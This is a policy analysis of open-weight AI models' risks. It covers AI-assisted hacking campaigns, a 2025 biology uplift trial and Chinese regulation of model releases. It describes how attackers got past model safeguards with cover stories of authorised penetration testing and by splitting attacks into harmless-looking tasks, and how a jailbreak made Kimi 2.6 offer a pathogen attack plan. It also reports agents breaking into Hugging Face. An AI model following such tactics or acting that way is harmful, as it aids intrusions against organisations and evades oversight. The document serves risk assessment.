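The software developer who blogs as antirez argues that open-weight models are the mildest AI risk. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a closed laboratory, while staff are testing a new model. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that prediction and is a good reason to regulate closed laboratories. But it doesn't show that a similar model would be safe if thousands of people ran it with less care than OpenAI.

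### Arguments for restriction

#### Nobody can monitor a downloaded model

A developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies, and SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that the remaining safeguards may not stop misuse.

Advocates of openness can answer that monitoring a closed model is hard, because attack and defence overlap so much that the developer has to guess which customers are criminals. If it is too strict, it blocks legitimate customers like Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers could arrange monitoring with the companies that host open-weight models for others, though this would probably catch only careless criminals.

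Monitoring is probably more useful against biological weapons, because fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help with dangerous viruses. A closed developer can therefore treat such requests with suspicion and review each one carefully.

#### Nobody can recall it

A release is permanent, so developers have good reason to wait whenever they expect to learn something important soon. Seger and colleagues thought some withheld models could become safe to release as society became more resilient.

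However, while a developer waits to release a model, researchers, hospitals and small businesses go without it, and the developer can always find something else to test. Users also like the permanence of open weights. A company that has built its systems around a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change it, raise the price or shut it down.

Developers can partly meet both concerns with a staged release. They can offer hosted access first, then publish the weights on a date set in advance unless tests reveal a serious problem. This gives outsiders time to find faults while the developer can still act on them.

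#### Biological defence may be too slow

After a cyberattack, engineers can sometimes release a fix the same day. Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models may help people use widely available materials to turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

The best reply is that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. Someone with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and skill, and governments can intervene there, for instance by requiring companies to screen DNA orders. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone.

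Those studies are old and tested access to information, whereas a newer model may be able to work out why an experiment failed. A developer could also accept Amodei's argument and still publish most models. It could remove the dangerous biology knowledge and release the rest, if the removal held up against retraining. Amodei mentions promising research on training models in separable parts.

#### The lag gives only a short warning

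The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so when a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, defenders have a few months before an open-weight model is likely to match it.

Suppose, with the same illustrative numbers, that defenders need six months to prepare and start when the closed model appears. If an open-weight model follows four months later, they are exposed for two months, and the marginal risk falls from $75 million to $25 million. If a biological defence took two years, they would be exposed for 20 months.

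Some advocates of openness could argue that the lag favours open release, because defenders with access to the best closed models would always be ahead of anyone using a downloaded one. That is fair, provided defenders do have access and enough people to fix the flaws the models find. A laboratory in California might find the flaws in a hospital's software, but the hospital won't be any safer four months later if its only technician is too overworked to fix them.

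### Bengio and the discussion in China

Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, raised doubts about openly distributing powerful AI systems in the future. He was speaking on a panel whose members disagreed about open source. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he proposed three principles, according to Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026): mandatory safety verification, standard methods of managing risk and a fair distribution of the gains from AI. Many people who favour openness also want the gains distributed fairly, but mandatory verification would require developers to show that a model was safe before sharing it.

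Bengio also took part in Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai that summer, with Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University. Open weights were one of the main topics. On 30 September the consultancy's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, published "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?", an essay on how China weighs the risks and benefits of open release.

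The framework that Concordia staff later wrote with contributors from Z.ai supports open release, but sets a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones.

Other Chinese experts, such as the legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have focused on governance. In August *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre, discussed whether open models could be global public goods and what governance problems they create. Views in China are too varied to fit a simple contrast between Chinese openness and American caution.

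Chinese officials have mostly accepted the releases. Tech Policy Press infers from their inaction that they did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. However, the Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce different rules for different tiers of model.

Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, gave a commercial reason for openness when he told ChinaTalk in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". The words "right now" suggest that this strategy could change.

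### What each company stands to gain

Nearly every company in this debate would make money if its side won.

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Led the July letter | Sells cloud computing, which people need to run open models |
| Nvidia | Signed | Sells the chips |
| Meta | Signed | Can put outsiders' improvements to its open models into its own products |
| Google | Signed | Sells closed models and cloud computing; publishes some smaller models |
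| OpenAI | Warned about powerful open models, then signed | Sells closed models; also publishes some open weights |
| Anthropic | Did not sign; opposes a ban, wants mandatory tests | Sells access to closed models that compete with free ones |
| Hugging Face | Signed | Runs the main site for sharing open models |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Publish weights | Sell hosted access; gain users whom their own machines couldn't serve |
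| Alibaba | Publishes some weights, keeps Qwen4-Max closed | Sells cloud computing and access to its best model |

Three days after launching K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights would let the company use "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in".

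Critics say Anthropic's caution also has a commercial motive. Kai-Fu Lee, whose company 01.AI develops open models, wrote that who didn't sign the letter was "far more interesting than who did". Uren cites an unnamed source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. If that source is right, some closed developers have been less tolerant of open models in private than in public. But the claim doesn't name Anthropic, and Amodei has denied ever seeking a ban.

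A company's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its evidence, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Statements against a company's interest deserve somewhat more weight. Anthropic would probably profit from a ban on Chinese models, so Amodei's opposition to one is mildly reassuring. It is also mildly reassuring that Z.ai's staff recommend stricter limits for open-weight models, since such limits could delay the company's own releases.

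### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are factual, and better research could settle them. Researchers could measure how much a given model helps a novice in a laboratory, or how quickly hospitals repair their software after a new model appears. They could also test whether a serious attempt can restore dangerous biological knowledge that has been removed from a large model. Amodei and the signatories both want more testing, so in principle they should be able to agree on what results would change their minds.

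Forecasts are harder to settle, because no experiment today can show whether open-weight models will still trail closed ones in 2028, or whether the first great disaster will start inside a laboratory, as antirez expects.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. For example, a model might certainly help millions of people at work but also raise the yearly chance of a pandemic by one in 10,000. Some people would compare the expected harms and benefits. Others would reject any avoidable increase in the risk of an irreversible disaster, particularly because most of the possible victims never agreed to it.

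People also differ in whom they fear most. Those who mainly fear terrorists will want a few accountable companies to control dangerous models, while those who mainly fear governments or large companies will see that control as the danger.

The most practical disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", which leaves developers free to publish until somebody shows a problem. *Beyond the Binary* would require developers to show that the risks are manageable before they publish. The signatories' rule works reasonably well for harms that start small and can be corrected, such as most fraud. It is a poor rule for pandemics, because nobody could demonstrate the harm until a pandemic had happened.

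### Would it help if one developer stopped?

A developer may keep a new model's weights private because it considers the model too dangerous. Whether this lowers the risk depends mainly on how soon someone else releases an equally capable model, and on what defenders do in the meantime.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, about a month before Z.ai planned to release the weights of GLM-5.3, which is considerably better at hacking. Keeping K3 private would therefore have delayed the spread of its hacking ability by only about a month. In the illustrative calculation, a month's delay saves $12.5 million if defenders use it to prepare, but only postpones the damage if they don't start preparing until weights appear.

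A halt by Z.ai would have mattered more, because no other open-weight model was known to be close to GLM-5.3 at hacking. The value of withholding a model therefore depends on how far ahead its developer is. A developer in fifth place can do little, while the leader may be able to delay a new danger by months.

If the leading developer stopped alone, it would lose customers, some of them to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Other developers might also follow its example, governments might take the warning more seriously, or competitors might just see a chance to catch up.

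Hedlin argues that the world would be less safe if the US as a whole gave up on open-weight models, because businesses and researchers abroad would still want cheap models they can modify and would choose Chinese ones. He also thinks the US, with an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, is in the best position to invent stronger safeguards and could spread them by releasing models that contain them. If both countries published advanced models, agreeing to common limits would require similar sacrifices from each, and China would have less reason to see an American proposal as an attack on its industry.

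His argument is convincing for ordinary users, who might well choose a safer American model if it were as good and as cheap. It is much weaker for criminals, who would pick whichever model was easiest to misuse. Releasing a safe model doesn't remove a dangerous one, so American releases would reduce the danger from misuse mainly if Chinese developers copied the safeguards or agreed to the same limits. Amodei similarly says that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's participation. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

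## Attacks, defence and experiments cited as evidence

Hackers have used both Chinese open-weight models and closed American ones, and security companies documented several of these attacks in 2025 and 2026. It is much less clear whether any attacker needed to download a model's weights. There is less evidence on biological weapons, and the main laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025.

### The attacks in 14 countries

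On 29 October 2026 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI agents to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and US defence and semiconductor companies. Ding and Anderson mention the case in a Bloomberg article, where they write that open-weight models attract hackers because hackers can run the models locally and change their settings.

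Vapor Panda used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes ARTEX as a "harness" that gives an AI model a command line, a shared record of what it has discovered, and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. ARTEX contains no model itself, so the group connected it mainly to a DeepSeek model, and also to a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

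CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. But it told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The higher figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

The AI mainly made the attacks faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a hacker working by hand typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could send more than 1,500. The agents tried several routes at once and switched when one failed, but they used familiar techniques. A person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator also supplied a 2022 file of authentication keys, which had probably not changed since. The agent used them to forge an administrator's login and read mailboxes, according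 to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

Vapor Panda had been spying on governments and companies since 2021. AI let this already experienced group attack many more targets in a short time.

This takes a lot of computing. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $140 at an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, or $7,000 at $5 per million. If all 200 targets took as much reading, the totals would be $28,000 and $1.4 million. A cheap model therefore makes it easier to attack so many targets, even if a more expensive one would do better against each.

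### Did the attackers download the weights?

It is unconfirmed whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used a hosted version. The answer affects what the case says about open release.

| How attackers run the model | Who can see their requests | Would keeping the weights private block this route? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek | No |
| A copy hosted by another company | That company | Yes |
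| A copy on machines they own or rent | Nobody else, normally | Yes |

The available evidence suggests hosted use. CrowdStrike warned of the danger of pairing ARTEX with "commercially available" models, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), though that phrase could also cover a downloaded model. In a separate ARTEX campaign against South Korean banks, CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash through a proxy or reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026). A reseller buys access from the company running the model and sells it on, so that company may see only the reseller's account.

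Amazon found stronger evidence of hosted use in a third set of attacks. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, ARTEX agents searched the internet for badly protected AI applications and stole their API keys, the codes that let software use a paid model. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for more searching, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Attackers running a downloaded model on their own machines would not need these keys.

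One case, however, may have involved a downloaded model. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described Chinese-speaking attackers who used a different program, CyberStrikeAI, to break into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. According to Help Net Security's account, the language model ran on the attackers' own server. Taken literally, this would mean they had a downloaded copy, but the server may only have run the software that contacted the model.

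The FBI gives reasons for DeepSeek's popularity that don't depend on open weights. In an alert on 13 November, it said Chinese models were the most common in the ARTEX installations it had analysed, with DeepSeek's Flash models dominating. It cited their abilities, their low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). A closed model with the same price and weak safeguards would presumably attract hackers too.

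TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm that tracks Chinese hackers, says the hackers like DeepSeek because they can customise it. It reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5 had not recorded any incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which the firm thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. This supports the view that hardware costs limit the misuse of very large models, at least for now.

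The Vapor Panda case is therefore good evidence that hackers use DeepSeek, but weak evidence that releasing the weights made the attacks possible. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have looked for the attacks and closed the accounts. Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that closing the accounts would have achieved little, because the group could have switched to another host or a downloaded copy. Keeping the weights private would have prevented both.

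### Attackers who used several models

The South Korean campaign shows how easily attackers combine open and closed models. CrowdStrike traced it to a suspect who may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek's model. The suspect also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which can run other companies' models.

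The hacker asked Claude where people usually sell stolen Korean data and how to find Telegram groups that trade it. Two banks reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). One person apparently carried out several intrusions within a few weeks, which is closer to the fear that AI will let individuals do the work of a team.

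A case from spring 2026 is closer to a direct comparison, because the same man tried both kinds of model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who calls himself "knaithe". He connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent program and sent it orders through Telegram. CybersecAsia reports that he also tried Claude Code and OpenAI's models, but their safeguards blocked his requests and led to his account being disabled. The DeepSeek model carried out his requests, and he breached at least three organisations.

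Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, which covers the same Unit 42 research, makes this look like weaker evidence that closed models' safeguards work. According to the article, the hacker used the American tools only a little, in a way consistent with comparing products, and also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models. The DeepSeek agent's attempts to break in failed, and he carried out the successful attacks by hand. Unit 42 judged the impact limited and found that he had not fully compromised any intended target.

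The two accounts agree that DeepSeek helped the hacker search for targets and known flaws. They disagree about how much the agent did alone, and about whether he turned away from the American models because of their safeguards or because he preferred another model. I give more weight to the second account because it lists each flaw and says whether the agent or the hacker exploited it.

### Espionage with Claude

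In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them.

The group had built a system around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical tasks, most of which looked harmless on their own. The group also told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing defences. Claude surveyed the targets' networks, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

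As in the Vapor Panda attacks a year later, people chose the targets and AI did most of the routine work, faster than any human could. So keeping weights private did not prevent this kind of misuse. The hackers' cover story also resembles the trick that the FBI says works on DeepSeek, which suggests that a plausible claim of authorised testing can get past the safeguards of both open and closed models.

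But Anthropic could see the attack while it was happening. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating its extent. It banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It could also use the hackers' requests to improve its detection. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own servers, the model's developer could have done none of this.

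The group had already entered some organisations when Anthropic detected it, so this isn't an example of safeguards preventing an attack. The account also comes from Anthropic itself, which benefits when people believe that closed developers can catch spies.

Anthropic may not catch every group that misuses Claude. TeamT5 reported that another group, Slime22, used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. CybersecAsia adds that the hackers posed as cybersecurity engineers. It is unclear whether Anthropic noticed the activity before TeamT5 did.

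### Biological misuse of Claude

In 2026, Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, Anthropic discovered this use partly because Claude is a closed system that the company oversees.

The disclosure gives limited support to both sides. People sought dangerous biological help from a closed model with some of the strictest safeguards in the industry, so these safeguards did not prevent every attempt. But the accounts left a record that someone could act on before any known attack.

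It is much harder to say how dangerous these people were. "Could support" is a broad phrase that might cover someone close to producing a pathogen, a legitimate researcher whose work has a possible military use, or a curious person with no laboratory. CBS News reports no attack and no finished weapon. Judging uplift would require knowing what Claude told these users that they could not easily have found elsewhere, and whether they could have used it. Anthropic has good reason to keep the most sensitive details private, but outsiders then have to rely on its judgement.

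### How stolen access hides the user

A developer's logs record the account that made a request, but may not show who typed it. Google's security researchers found criminals breaking into companies' cloud accounts, taking their API keys and selling access to the AI models. One service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use. A supplier to Jet Night used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

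If one of Jet Night's customers asked a closed model for help with an attack, the request would appear to come from the company that owned the stolen key. The developer could block the request or close the account, but it might not learn who the attacker was. Closing the account would also punish the company whose key was stolen.

The misuse still leaves traces that a downloaded model would not. A sudden jump in charges can alert the victim, who can cancel the key. Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had cancelled their keys. Stolen access therefore weakens the claim that developers can identify people who misuse closed models, but developers and their customers can still cut those people off.

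### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct what the agents had done. Such work involves reading attack code and working out its purpose, often by taking it apart. Closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this as an attempt to build an attack, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which carries a Reuters report, says Hugging Face found the more tightly restricted US models less useful for the forensic work.

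This is the clearest practical example of an open-weight model helping defenders. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the best closed models, but it did not refuse the work. Its compliance with technical hacking requests, which had worried evaluators, was an advantage here. Stronger refusal training might have made it useless to Hugging Face as well, unless the company had retrained the model to stop refusing.

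GLM-5.2 helped investigate the break-in afterwards but did not stop it. Experienced investigators could probably have done the same analysis without AI, though more slowly, and nobody has published a measurement of the time saved. Hugging Face also has the machines and expertise to run a very large model within days. Many hospitals and small businesses do not, and in an emergency they would have to ask someone else to run it.

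Approved access to a less restricted closed model might have met the same need, so the case supports releasing weights mainly to the extent that closed developers don't provide such access quickly.

### What a laboratory trial found

Researchers can easily get some open-weight models to produce alarming text about weapons. The security company Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its system instructions and convincing it that it was in a sandbox. When the tester asked the model to suggest uses for its new freedom, it offered a plan for an attack with a designed pathogen. Mindgard told Moonshot about the test but had received no reply when CBS News reported it. The test shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the plan would work or that a beginner could carry it out.

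Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for example by being more skilled with computers.

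The models did not help more people complete the core sequence of tasks. About 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The groups were roughly equal in size, so that is about four people against five, and one person could have changed the result.

The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. If 20% of novices would complete a task without AI, the central estimate implies that 28% would complete it with AI, and the interval runs from about 15% to 52%.

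The trial is reasonable evidence against a huge effect from these models, such as a tenfold increase on a typical task, but poor evidence that they had no effect. So few people finished the whole sequence that a trial of this size would probably miss a true doubling of the completion rate. Small improvements in each task can also compound. If a process has five steps and AI makes success on each one 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all five rises about fivefold, as long as the steps are independent and the initial chance of success at each is low enough to rise that much. The completion rates showed no such increase, but they rest on only about nine successes.

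Advocates of open release can cite the trial as evidence that good answers from a model do not automatically give people laboratory skills. It supports their claim that practical experience, equipment and materials are serious obstacles. It is also much more relevant than a test of whether a model will answer dangerous questions.

The result does not transfer easily to the models of late 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, the best of them probably passed the general level of mid-2025 closed models in early 2026, though the lag in biology is less certain. A newer model may be better at looking at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong. People have also had more practice at asking models for help. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the basic skills and might gain more from a model that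 can answer advanced questions.

No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. Such a trial would cost much more than a multiple-choice test because it needs laboratory space and weeks of participants' time. But researchers could repeat the 2025 design with a recent open-weight model, preferably with its refusals removed, and recruit enough people to detect a twofold effect. They should also include a group with some laboratory training. The results would be out of date within a year or so, but they would still be better evidence about biological risk than more examples of alarming chatbot answers.

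### Why known cases are a biased sample

The documented attacks came to light in very different ways.

| Case | Models | How investigators learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| Biological misuse | Claude | Anthropic oversaw its own service |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and an unidentified model | CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions |
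| South Korean banks | DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6, Claude | The attacker left his files open to the internet |
| Theft of API keys | Not identified | The agents sent records of their work to Amazon's decoy systems |
| Firm selling hacking tools | ChatGPT | Researchers found thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive |

In the first two cases, the developer could look for misuse in its own records. In the others, investigators relied mainly on traces the attackers left, and two of the discoveries depended on unprotected files. A more careful attacker running a downloaded model would have no account with the developer and might leave no readable files. The victim might detect the intrusion but have no way to tell whether the attacker used a model to plan it, or which one. TeamT5 says it could not always identify the model even in the attacks it studied.

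A list of known cases can't show whether people misuse closed or downloaded models more, because nobody knows what share of cases investigators discover for each kind. Suppose people misuse closed models 100 times in a year and investigators discover half of those cases, while people misuse downloaded models 400 times and investigators discover only 5%. The public would then know of 50 cases with closed models and 20 with downloaded ones, although misuse of downloaded models was four times as common. With other detection rates, the same public figures could mean that people misused closed models more.

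The bias can also work against Chinese models. The FBI's finding that DeepSeek dominates comes from installations of one Chinese program, so it is weak evidence about criminals who use other tools. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet by early November, and that the true number of installations is probably far higher. People who leave their control pages exposed may also be less skilled than those who hide them, and may prefer different models. Closed developers can choose which cases of misuse to publish, so their disclosures are not a complete count either.

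Records would improve if companies that host open-weight models reported attacks they find on their servers, and if security firms stated in each report whether the attacker used a hosted service, a reseller or a downloaded copy. Investigators would still depend largely on seized computers and attackers' mistakes when attackers run their own copies privately.

The gap is probably widest in biology. A company that suffers a cyberattack can often find signs of it afterwards, even if it never learns which model the attacker used. Someone who asks a downloaded model for help with a pathogen may leave no evidence outside his computer until he orders materials or releases what he has made.

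## How governments and developers have begun to limit releases

No binding Chinese rule requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights. The government has issued safety guidance, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls that would cover the country's strongest models. Several Chinese developers have delayed releases, reduced their models' hacking abilities or kept weights private.

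### What Chinese law requires

China's binding AI rules mostly cover services that companies offer to the public in China and the content those services produce. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that China imposes only "modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose models on which other products are built. She explains that while Chinese models lagged behind, officials saw model safety as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough.

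Companies must complete registration and content tests before launching a chatbot in China, but these requirements have little effect on model weights that someone downloads and runs in another country.

The Cyberspace Administration has been slow to change this. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the regulator, after issuing its rules on generative AI, turned to guidance from the standards body TC260 instead of new binding law. Legislators added a passage on AI to China's cybersecurity law in 2025, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the revision created no new obligations for developers and did not address the use of AI in cyberattacks. In September 2025, TC260 also published guidelines on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, which could help after a disaster but don't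 cover when a developer should withhold a model.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the main official account of the risks that Chinese regulators see in AI. The first version came out in September 2024, and new ones followed in September 2025 and September 2026. The framework covers loss of control and help with weapons. However, it is guidance, and it sets no capability level at which a company must add safeguards or stop.

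Loss of control has become more prominent with each version of the framework. The 2024 version mentioned it as a possible future risk. The 2025 version added a governing principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, which China Daily (2025) called a significant shift. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He listed humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework should protect. Version 3.0 adds the more specific worry that AI development could accelerate beyond human control.

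The second version also warned that open-source foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this acknowledgement significant but found the proposed response unsatisfying, because the drafters only asked for better assessment of how security flaws spread from such models. That would help a business that unknowingly builds a product on a faulty model, but it would not stop a criminal from deliberately retraining a sound one.

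### Proposals for tiered rules

Some Chinese legal scholars want stricter rules for the most capable open models. The Jamestown Foundation describes a roundtable in May 2026, convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

| Technology | Treatment under Chen's proposal |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files a notice with regulators |
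| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment before release |
| Core technology that affects national security | Normally no open release, or only limited release under strict control |

Huang Li, who receives research support from a major state fund, has proposed a "negative list" of models whose weights developers could not publish. It would include any model that people could use to work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon, and any model whose published weights could help them find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would probably cover every strong coding model, because finding flaws is part of repairing software.

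By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience. No tiered system has become law, and an engineer at Z.ai gave the Jamestown Foundation a reason to think one unnecessary. He argued that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the one actor that does, the United States, already has stronger models. His argument is reasonable for threats from other states but less reassuring about criminals, who can rent machines and may have smaller targets, such as a hospital.

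### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech that both supporters and critics of open release could quote. The first of his four views on AI development included a call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the second, he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable.

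Graham Webster concludes in Tech Policy Press that the Chinese government wants both security and development and hasn't decided how to balance them. He rejects the interpretation that Xi was endorsing open weights regardless of the danger. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to China's 2017 AI plan, which predates today's language models, and Xi has long described security and development as depending on each other.

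Near the end of the speech, Xi said China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI, a US research institute that wants governments to cooperate against the danger of superintelligence, compiled the quotations as evidence that China is willing to do so.

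Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies is more cautious in her DigiChina comment. She notes that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control in connection with AI, after a remark in January about future technologies in general. But "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks it isn't clear that China's leaders share the concerns of researchers who study whether a model's goals match its operators' intentions.

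Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what developers can publish. The speech had little immediate effect on open release. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights ten days later, a day ahead of schedule.

Webster doubts that the government would change its mind out of fear that dissidents might use downloaded models, because getting online in China involves identity checks and surveillance, and few dissidents could obtain the hardware that the best models need. He thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could plausibly lead to restrictions. The Commerce Ministry emphasised the same danger two months later.

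### The draft export controls

Officials had been discussing export limits with AI companies since at least early July. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, according to the Jamestown Foundation. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says the talks covered both closed and open-weight models. Officials also considered making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

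On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

The proposal would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The banned group includes AI that generates and alters malicious code, agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The restricted group includes AI that helps find software flaws, some kinds of agents, and the core technology of the most advanced large models.

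#### Which models would need a licence

A large model would fall under the controls if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as being in the world's top ten.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) seems to combine the size and ranking conditions with a requirement that the developer used "important data", a broad category of information that could harm national security or public safety if leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on important data as a separate reason for needing a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) also treats the three conditions above as alternatives. Both went through the draft entry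 by entry, so their reading is probably right.

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. One reason is that mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

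Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. If 50 billion parameters are active at once, training takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the limit. If all 2 trillion are active, training takes 3.6 × 10²⁶, well over the limit. The parameter threshold would cover the model in either case.

ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. But size is a poor measure of danger, since GLM-5.3 is below that threshold and much better at hacking than K3. Only the ranking condition would be likely to cover it. A company could also design a model to stay just under 2 trillion parameters.

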